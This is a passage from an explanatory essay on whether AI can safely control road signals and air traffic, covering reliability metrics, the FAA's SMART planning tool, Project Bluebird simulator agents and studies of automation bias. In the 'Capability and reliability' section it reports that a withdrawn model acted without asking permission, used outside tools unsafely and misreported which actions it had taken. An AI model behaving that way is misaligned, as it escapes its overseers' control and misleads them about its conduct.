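A mathematics problem normally gives complete and true information, but detectors, cameras and radar can all fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, cope with faults. Faults such as timeouts and error messages were injected with a probability of 20%, and most models coped well. But a timeout is easy to notice, whereas a faulty detector's false report of an empty lane looks exactly like a true one.

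Unlike a theorem, traffic changes in response to whatever controls it. An aircraft that turns to avoid one conflict may create another. Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose ten cars join a lane in every 90-second signal cycle, but the green light lets only nine through. After an hour and a half, the queue is 60 cars long. At 7 meters per car, it stretches back 420 meters, far enough to block an intersection 400 meters away.

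A mathematics benchmark can include the hardest problems its writers know, but some of the hardest situations in traffic control are ones that nobody thought to test. Eadicicco (2025) interviewed Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, for *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?* Sagun considers stress in a pilot's voice a key sign that something is wrong, and he thinks it is unclear whether AI can detect it. A system could be excellent at geometry and still miss a rare call in which the pilot's tone mattered more than the words.

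Controlling traffic also requires staying within limits on authority, whereas a proof can use any valid method. A program that optimizes signals must not shorten the clearance time after a yellow, and a controller must not send an aircraft into a colleague's airspace without the colleague's agreement. A solution that breaks such a rule is dangerous even when the arithmetic is right, because other people rely on the rule.

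A benchmark average usually counts every wrong answer the same. In traffic control, one mistake may cause a delay of a few seconds and another may cause a collision, so two systems with the same average can have very different worst cases.

Most of these differences shrink when a system plans in advance. If a model proposes signal timings or a departure schedule, people have time to test the plan in a simulation and reject it if it fails. The main risks are then bad reasoning and assumptions, which are much closer to the risks in applied mathematics. A model could also use its mathematical skill to help write an ordinary control program. Engineers would then need evidence that the program itself is safe, however capable the model is.

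### Capability and reliability

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes the newer model as more capable than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it would also proceed without asking permission, sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and be less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken.

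Because these are two different models, the episode illustrates but does not prove that a model that is brilliant at mathematics will overstep its authority. Sometimes capability and the tendency to stay within scope improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both more capable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. This is a developer's account of its own product. But if both accounts are right, capability rose twice in a row while the tendency to stay within scope first improved and then got worse, a change that someone watching only capability would have missed.

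How capable a model looks also depends on how reliable it has to be. METR's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is expected to complete in half its attempts. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models do better on shorter tasks. It estimates both by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to a model's successes and failures.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If the same curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length still applied at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds and the 99.9% horizon a little over 2 seconds. These figures only illustrate how steeply the horizon can shrink. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

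A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If operators could tell in advance which tasks the model would always complete, they could use it for those and do the others themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this property, which they call outcome consistency, separately from accuracy. They run each task five times and calculate the share of successes, *p*. The task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both 80% accurate can differ in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of solving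 each task has a true consistency of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The first agent is much easier to make safe because people can learn where it fails.

Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness to changed conditions. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also remained sensitive to harmless rewordings of their instructions. However, recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

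This is useful evidence that a system can be accurate without being equally reliable, but it covers only two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service benchmark, and the paper suggests that that benchmark's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier. Controlling traffic signals is even more structured, so the gap between accuracy and reliability might be smaller there.

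Evidence also suggests that greater reliability is part of what makes models more capable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the time horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is plausible because one uncorrected error can ruin a long task. But recovering from a mistake in software is different from recovering after two aircraft have come too close.

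According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if its output takes effect directly.

### What 99.9% accuracy means for 44,000 flights

The Federal Aviation Administration handles more than 44,000 flights a day, as Eadicicco reports. Assume that each flight receives 20 instructions and that a computer gets 99.9% of them right, which would be an outstanding score on most benchmarks. The number of wrong instructions each day is

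44,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 880.

This is not enough to reject the computer. Human controllers also give wrong instructions, so a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same traffic. The 880 wrong instructions would also not necessarily cause any accidents.

The harm depends on which instructions are wrong. If all 880 errors send aircraft on slightly longer routes, they waste fuel and time. But if one in ten could bring two aircraft too close together, the system makes 88 dangerous errors a day. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as mostly benign with a few catastrophic ones, a pattern that average accuracy does not show.

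Different controllers' mistakes are likely to be scattered across the day and the country, while a single program may repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. If a line of storms triggers that mistake, hundreds of the day's errors could occur in one region in a single afternoon, when the people there have the least time to catch them.

Suppose three safeguards can catch the computer's errors: a controller watching the display, the short-term conflict alert and the warning system on board the aircraft. If each misses one dangerous error in ten, and their misses are independent, then 88 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.088 errors a day get past all three, or about one every 11 days. Even then, the aircraft may avoid a collision by luck.

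But safeguards can fail together. If an aircraft's own equipment reports the wrong altitude, the same error can reach the computer, the controller's display, the conflict alert and another aircraft's warning system. If one in ten of the 88 dangerous errors had a shared cause like this and got past every safeguard, about nine would get through each day. That is roughly a hundred times as many as before, although the computer is still 99.9% accurate.

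The person watching the display is a safeguard, but how well they catch errors can depend on the computer's reputation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who divide their effort between projects they do with an AI. If people judge the AI correctly, a more capable one improves the joint result. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. Qi and Wang's model describes office projects, and they did not test it on air traffic. But if something similar happened in a control room, improving the computer's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.95% would halve its errors and could still leave more of them uncaught. For example, if dangerous errors fell from 88 to 44 a day but the controller began to miss three in ten rather than one in ten, about 13 a day would get through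 to the automatic warnings, up from about 9.

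## How far have AI systems got in running signals and air traffic?

AI has got furthest in planning. In the United States, an AI tool now recommends routes and departure times for flights across the country, and people decide whether to use them. On the roads, adaptive programs have retimed signals without human approval since the 1970s, but within limits that the signal controller and the conflict monitor enforce. AI agents have also kept aircraft apart in the simulator tests described below.

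### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its tool Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on June 22 that Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, would build it. The same contract covers a new data system for the FAA's national command center. The contract's $875 million pays for both products over 12 years, though news reports often give it as the price of SMART alone.

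SMART is meant to help airlines and the FAA coordinate their plans. They plan from different data and on different timelines, according to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, so they may not discover a conflict until a flight is at the gate or in the air. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity and recommend changes. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes SMART's purpose as cutting delays and cancellations rather than improving safety.

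Before a SMART recommendation affects a flight, FAA specialists in Washington review it and send suggestions to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards the suggestions to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers accept or reject them and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

This puts SMART in the strategic layer of air traffic management, along with flow management. The fact sheet calls it a "planning layer" that gives everyone a shared view before flights depart. SMART may do a little more than that. On launch day, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford spoke of making "subtle trajectory changes", and the fact sheet says SMART updates its recommendations throughout the day. But planning and revising a flight's route is a different job from keeping that flight 5 miles from the next one.

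A bad plan can still make the controllers' job harder. Suppose one sector of airspace can handle 40 aircraft an hour and expects 30. SMART forecasts that a storm will block the sector next door, so managers move 10 flights across. If the storm drifts into the first sector instead and cuts its capacity to 25 an hour, its controllers will still have 40 aircraft due in that hour. They can cope, for example by holding aircraft further back, but they have less margin for a mistake of their own.

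### "The AI does the math"

In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, an NPR interview, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said that the company's product "is not about automating air traffic control". "The AI does the math, the AI does the computation," he said, and the human operator is "the judge". Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the product essentially "dumb AI".

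Buckendorf's claim is more modest than the everyday argument for computer control, which treats the mathematics as nearly the whole job. He has the machine do the mathematics and a person make the decision. This is sensible for a planning tool, because the person has time to reject a bad plan.

The value of the human decision depends on what the human can check. A traffic manager cannot recompute a forecast that draws on 200 data streams, but she can compare it with her own weather display, her knowledge of the local airspace and what happened the last time SMART made a similar suggestion. If these agree with the forecast only because they use the same weather data, her approval adds little. People also tend to check a machine less as they get used to it.

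SMART uses predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis (2026) in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. House Democrats have worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, a fault usually associated with the generative models behind chatbots. If Davis is right, SMART is more likely to make a wrong forecast, such as predicting a storm in the wrong place.

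### The dispute over the launch

The FAA began limited operations on September 21, 2026, at the three large airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International. The region was a sensitive choice because an army helicopter and a passenger jet had collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people.

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected the same day, saying the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* printed a fuller statement, in which he said he had learned that controllers had no say in the design and no training before the launch. He wanted the FAA to suspend SMART until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress testing showed it was safe.

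The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, supported part of this account, saying that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", as quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. It therefore declined to say how the system would affect controllers, who would have to handle the traffic it rearranged. The FAA launched the tool without the union's help, though this is not evidence that SMART works badly.

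Beyer's phrase "Americans' lives in its hands" fits a tool that separates aircraft better than one that schedules flights. His complaint about missing evidence is stronger, and it would apply to any tool that changes how much traffic reaches a controller. Dave Riley, a retired controller, was milder in both NPR stories. He called SMART a step in the right direction, but thought the FAA was overselling it and that it would do little about the shortage of controllers.

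Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on October 2 that a "good conversation" with Bedford had relieved some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking the FAA to pause SMART. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he again asked for controllers' feedback and independently verified testing.

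The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published the letter, dated October 9. The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. Their questions give a fair idea of what is missing from the public record:

- whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk assessment, and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date
- how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage
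- how the FAA records which recommendations managers accept and which they override
- what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation that was supposed to come before a national rollout

On October 13, a group of 23 House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted to know whether the FAA had measurable standards for SMART's safety, effectiveness and reliability.

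### What the FAA has published

The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route centers on November 10, 50 days after the launch, so a 90-day evaluation would have had 40 days left. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) and *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) both report that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Davis reports that officials have said SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before the expansion. That may well be true, but we can't tell from it what the tests found.

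According to the announcement, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That comes to 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. The largest time saving was 42 minutes, on a flight from Tampa to Dallas (Associated Press story, reposted by HeadTopics as *Questions swirl around FAA’s new SMART AI system*, 2026).

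These numbers are encouraging for a planning tool, but they are incomplete even as a measure of delay. Some of the 180 flights might have got a better route without SMART, because dispatchers and traffic managers were rerouting flights long before it existed. The average also covers only the flights that SMART helped to reroute. If rerouting one flight saves it 10 minutes but delays two others by 6 minutes each, total delay rises by 2 minutes, while the reported average is still a saving of 10 minutes.

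The figures provide almost no evidence about safety. They don't show how often SMART's forecasts were wrong, how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether any sector ended up with more traffic than its controllers could comfortably handle. The FAA may have all of this data, but until it publishes it, outsiders have only the FAA's word that SMART is safe and no data showing that it is dangerous.

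Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country, and many people suspected SMART. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that evening that "you just can't rule out anything at this point", according to Carr in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*. The FAA soon ruled SMART out. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that officials had found problems with aging equipment and that flights resumed after more than four hours.

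Air Space Intelligence also denied any connection. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports that Duffy blamed a project to replace old copper wire, saying the project had sent too much data and overwhelmed the network. The FAA and its contractor both have an interest in clearing SMART, but their explanation is specific and fits a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Carr, that the fault appeared to lie in a telecommunications network run by another company. Even without that explanation, the timing was weak evidence against SMART. Fifty days around Washington without a reported accident would also be only weak evidence in its favor, because accidents are rare with or without it.

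### AI that keeps aircraft apart

Keeping aircraft separated is a much harder test. The most realistic attempt is Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of Britain's en route air traffic control. When the project began in 2021, its stated aim was to build an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials alongside human controllers.

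The project's simulator is a "digital twin", a computer model of real airspace that draws on records of real flights. It is probabilistic, so two aircraft given the same instruction may climb at different rates, as real aircraft do. If every simulated aircraft climbed at exactly 2,000 feet a minute, an AI agent in training could learn to direct one aircraft past another with no margin for error. In a probabilistic simulator, doing that would soon cause a loss of separation.

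Bluebird's researchers also changed how they mark the agents. In *Human-in-the-loop testing of AI agents for Air Traffic Control with a regulated assessment framework*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) base their tests on the regulator-certified simulator course that British trainee controllers take. Human instructors judge the agent's work much as they would a trainee's. Many academic tests only count how often aircraft come too close, but an instructor can also mark an agent down for acting late, giving too many instructions, or making a plan that works only if nothing goes wrong.

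This is much more realistic, but a pass would mean less for an AI agent than for a trainee. The exam doesn't test things every human can do, such as coping with an unusual call sign, and an AI agent may fail at those. Before working alone, even human trainees who pass control live traffic with an instructor beside them who can take over.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a Bluebird agent that accounts for uncertainty when it plans. It chooses from a library of maneuvers that experts helped to write. Before it commits to one, it runs the digital twin forward to check whether the plan still works if the wind changes, a pilot is slow to respond or radio contact fails. Because it follows rules, people can trace why it chose a plan. Its early tests used simplified scenarios, so they support the design more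 than they show that the agent is ready for busy airspace.

In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun used language models to control aircraft in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. The models could retrieve traffic information from the simulator, send instructions to aircraft and look up notes from earlier conflicts in an "experience library". The best setups resolved all but one of 120 scenarios, with up to four aircraft each, in which aircraft were about to come too close together.

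That is impressive for models not built for air traffic, but it is far from a safe failure rate. A controller who failed to resolve 3% of conflicts would soon lose the job, yet an agent with that true failure rate would still have about a 12% chance of failing no more than once in 120 scenarios. The chance is higher when researchers try several setups and report the best.

Longer tests have produced higher scores on narrower tasks. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The agents, which could only change aircraft speeds, resolved 99.97% of conflicts where routes crossed and all conflicts where routes merged in dense simulated traffic. That leaves three in every 10,000 crossing conflicts unresolved, and the simulation did not include pilots who misheard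 an instruction or declared an emergency.

### Signals that adjust themselves

Road signals have a much longer record of computer control on real streets. Two adaptive systems from the 1970s are still in wide use. SCOOT, from Britain, uses detectors well upstream of each intersection to predict when cars will arrive. It adjusts the splits, offsets and cycle length by a few seconds at a time, so no single decision can change the signals much. SCATS, from Sydney, relies mainly on detectors at the stop line. It measures how fully traffic used the last green and adjusts the next cycle to match.

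Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, treats each intersection as a scheduling problem. Every few seconds, its program groups approaching cars into clusters, works out which order of green lights would delay them least, and sends neighboring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Because the program plans for each intersection separately, the system needs no central computer to plan for the whole city.

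Google's Green Light uses Google Maps data to estimate how traffic moves through an intersection, then suggests changes to the signal timings, such as a better offset between two signals. The city's engineers decide whether to make the changes. An engineer can usually understand and check a new offset in a few minutes, so this advice is much easier to judge than a forecast built from 200 data streams.

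| System | Who makes the change | Reported result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | The program | About 12% less delay than good fixed timings | City streets |
| Surtrac | The program | About 25% shorter trips and 40% less waiting | Nine intersections in Pittsburgh |
| Green Light | A city engineer | Up to 30% fewer stops, on Google's early estimate | City streets |
| Research controllers that use learning or language models | The program | Shorter trips and queues than standard methods in many tests | Mostly simulators |

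These results are all about delay, stops or travel time. Smoother traffic may also be safer, since cars that stop less often have fewer chances to rear-end each other. In one of the few studies of crashes, Ma, Fontaine and colleagues (2016) compared crashes before and after Virginia installed another adaptive system at 47 intersections, and estimated a fall of about 17%. They found no statistically significant change in fatal or injury crashes, which are rarer and so harder to study. The signals kept their usual protections, so the study is evidence about adaptive timing with those protections in place.

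Research controllers based on reinforcement learning usually choose which traffic movement gets the next green light, and are trained with a reward for keeping queues or waiting times short. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make the same choice. The model takes in a description of the queues in each lane, reasons about them in words and picks the next green. The researchers tested it in a traffic simulator with data from cities including Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, and measured travel time, queue length and waiting time.

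Average delay can improve even when some drivers wait much longer. Suppose a controller saves 95 drivers on the main road 10 seconds each but makes 5 drivers on a side street wait 3 minutes longer. The 950 seconds saved outweigh the 900 seconds added, so average delay falls by half a second. The simulator records a success and doesn't count the risk that one of the five runs the red light.

Simulators are also poor places to look for crashes, because their standard driver models keep a safe distance by design and normally obey the lights. The controller typically picks from a list of greens that don't conflict, and the simulator adds the yellow in between. Real installations should work the same way, but a high score under these conditions shows only that the program can choose well from safe options, not what it would do if it could set the options itself.

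### Results that depend on a safety net

People often filtered an AI system's output before it could do harm, which makes the system's record hard to interpret. Suppose a planning tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad. Managers reject 80 of the bad ones and carry out the other 920 recommendations, of which only 20, about 2%, are bad. If a city or an aviation agency removed the managers because of that record, the share of bad decisions would rise to 10%. Learning how the tool would perform alone requires studying the recommendations that people rejected, so the lawmakers' question about how the FAA tracks overrides is a good one.

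Running an AI agent in the background on live traffic would avoid part of this problem. The agent could track real aircraft and record the instructions it would have given, while controllers directed the traffic. Researchers could then see how it handled real weather, faulty data and odd requests, at no risk to passengers. But once the agent's choice differed from the controller's, the aircraft would follow the controller, and only a simulator could show where the agent's instruction would have led.

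The systems with the best evidence from real streets also have the least freedom to act. SCOOT can shift a light change by only a few seconds, and the roadside controller can override a dangerous signal display. Its decades of use therefore offer little guidance on an agent that can send an aircraft anywhere in a sector.

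## What happens when people supervise a system they overtrust?

Human supervision, which people who want a computer to run traffic often propose, helps only if the supervisor notices the computer's mistakes. In experiments since the 1990s, people with an automated aid have often missed problems that they would have caught without it, and followed wrong advice while better information was in front of them. These errors are a reason not to count the supervisor as a separate, fully alert safeguard, though rarely a reason to get rid of the aids, which usually improve performance overall.

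### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. An air traffic controller shows it if she accepts a computer's suggestion to turn an aircraft left without looking at what is on the left. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. She would be complacent if the computer sent the instructions itself and she looked at the display too rarely to catch a bad one.

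Automation bias produces two kinds of errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

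Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias comes partly from errors of judgment, such as giving a computer's advice too much weight, but it also happens when people don't take in evidence that the advice is wrong. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

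Looking less often at a reliable machine is not always a mistake. Suppose a fault in a signal timing plan causes delays until somebody notices it. Each check costs *c*, faults occur *λ* times an hour, and an unnoticed fault costs *h* an hour. A supervisor who checks every *T* hours finds a fault after *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is about

*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*). If *c* is 1, *h* is 200 and there is one fault every 100 hours, the best interval is one hour. If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval is ten hours. A perfectly sensible supervisor will then take ten times as long to find each fault, and the harm from faults will fall by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

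Occasional checks work for timing plans because a fault remains until someone finds it. But aircraft on converging courses can collide between checks, so a controller who looks up only occasionally may be using her time sensibly and still be useless as a safeguard.

### Students with a fallible aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. In a simple flight simulator, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

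On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. On six other events, the aid prompted an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, and the students took it about 65% of the time.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, Skitka found that the students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Asking supervisors how reliable they think a system is may therefore not reveal whether they rely on it too much.

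### How much a human backup is worth

The experiment can be used to check a common assumption in safety calculations. The chance that an aid and a person both miss an event is

P(aid misses) × P(person misses, given that the aid missed).

People often estimate how often an aid and its user both miss an event by multiplying the aid's miss rate by the person's miss rate when working alone, which treats the two as independent. The aid missed 6% of events and unaided students missed 3% of those events, so independence would give 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or 0.18 joint misses per 100 events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid missed, or 2.44 joint misses per 100 events, which is nearly 14 times as many.

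Both groups faced the same events, so the aided students missed more because they had an aid. Joint misses can also rise when some events are hard for everyone to see, but that would have affected both groups. The factor of 14 should not be applied to a real control room, where the aid and the staff will both be different, but assuming that they miss events independently would also require evidence.

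The same data contain the best argument for keeping the aid. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, about 2 fewer on the events where it gave no prompt, and about 4 fewer on the events where it gave a wrong one, for a net gain of about 5.

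Whether 11 gained is worth 6 lost depends on how harmful a mistake on each event would be. If a mistake on an event the aid got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others, the aid would have made the students less safe while raising their score. This could easily happen in traffic control, where a program may do worst in rare situations that are already dangerous, such as a storm or an equipment failure.

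### Pilots and controllers

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to the students' in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today also describes. The alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other signs of a fire were available, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterward, they said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

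Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If controllers do the same, an honest incident report may include a check that never happened or evidence that never appeared.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking suggested that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This study comes closest to the supervision that an automated control tower would need, though it was a simulation.

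People may miss more of a system's failures when its reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed the same, and they caught 33% of its failures. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes, and they caught 82%. When people had only the engine automation to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

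People usually install automation so that staff can take on other work, and this experiment suggests that the other work makes them miss failures. A controller who supervises a program for one sector may be a good safeguard. If managers respond to the program's success by giving her three sectors, she may miss more failures, even though the program hasn't changed.

### Looking without seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows why requiring people to check a system they overtrust, and recording that they did, is not enough. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the researchers explicitly warned them to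 check its diagnoses. The fourth group had no aid.

The diagnostic aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without it misdiagnosed that fault. But 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent more time than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

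To test this, researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the aid, and five of these had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

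These numbers are small, but they suggest that a log of a supervisor opening the right screens is weak evidence of supervision. Software in a control center could record that a manager displayed the weather map before approving a new route, but not whether she noticed that the storm was somewhere else.

Manzey's students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for simple faults, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones, which also required them to adjust the system and watch the result. The drop is small, but checking is most useful for complex faults.

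### Errors that are not laziness

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that "complacency" is too simple an explanation for supervisors' mistakes, because it implies that they just need to try harder. Their main example is software that marks possible signs of cancer on breast X-rays. It was meant to catch what doctors overlooked, without ever causing them to miss a cancer. In practice it reduced some doctors' mistakes on some cases and increased other doctors' mistakes on others. This happened even among doctors who said they did not trust it.

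Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A doctor may stop searching before covering the whole image. A doctor may also treat a missing mark as evidence that a suspicious area is harmless, although the software was designed only to draw attention to areas, not to diagnose them. Or a doctor may want stronger evidence before acting without the software's support, and wait to see whether it marks a borderline shadow that would once have been enough to recall the patient.

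A controller who overtrusts conflict alert might wait for it to sound before separating two aircraft, when without the system she might have acted as soon as their courses looked doubtful. If the alert fails, she will have lost the time she needed. She could come to wait for the alert without ever feeling that she had handed over responsibility.

Even correct prompts can cause errors, because examining any prompt leaves the user less time to look for problems the tool has missed. A more sensitive tool normally produces more false prompts as well as more correct ones, so it can cause people to miss more of the problems it doesn't flag.

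### Why supervision gets harder as automation improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then ask people to watch for the machine's failures. People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens.

Operators who no longer do the job also lose practice at it, and then have to take over when conditions are worst. Bainbridge concluded that they may need more training than before. An air traffic center with a very good program for keeping aircraft apart might have to pay for regular simulator time for controllers who seldom use those skills at work. If it cuts the training because the program works so well, the controllers become less able to take over as trust in the program grows.

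Her argument poses a particular problem for the usual case for computer-run air traffic. If a computer should direct aircraft because it does the mathematics better than people, people cannot supervise it by redoing the mathematics. A controller who could never work out the best order for 30 arrivals can still see that two of them are converging, but not whether a small turn now will cause a conflict 20 minutes later.

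There is some evidence that skills do fade. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on a study suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. In a more recent medical study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterward.

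That study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Manzey's experiment found a narrower effect over two days. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves got better at controlling the system by hand, but those whose aid had carried them out did not. All the groups kept their ability to diagnose faults.

### Supervising current AI

Automation bias persists with newer systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the supplied rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience considerably reduced the effect of wrong ratings but did not eliminate it.

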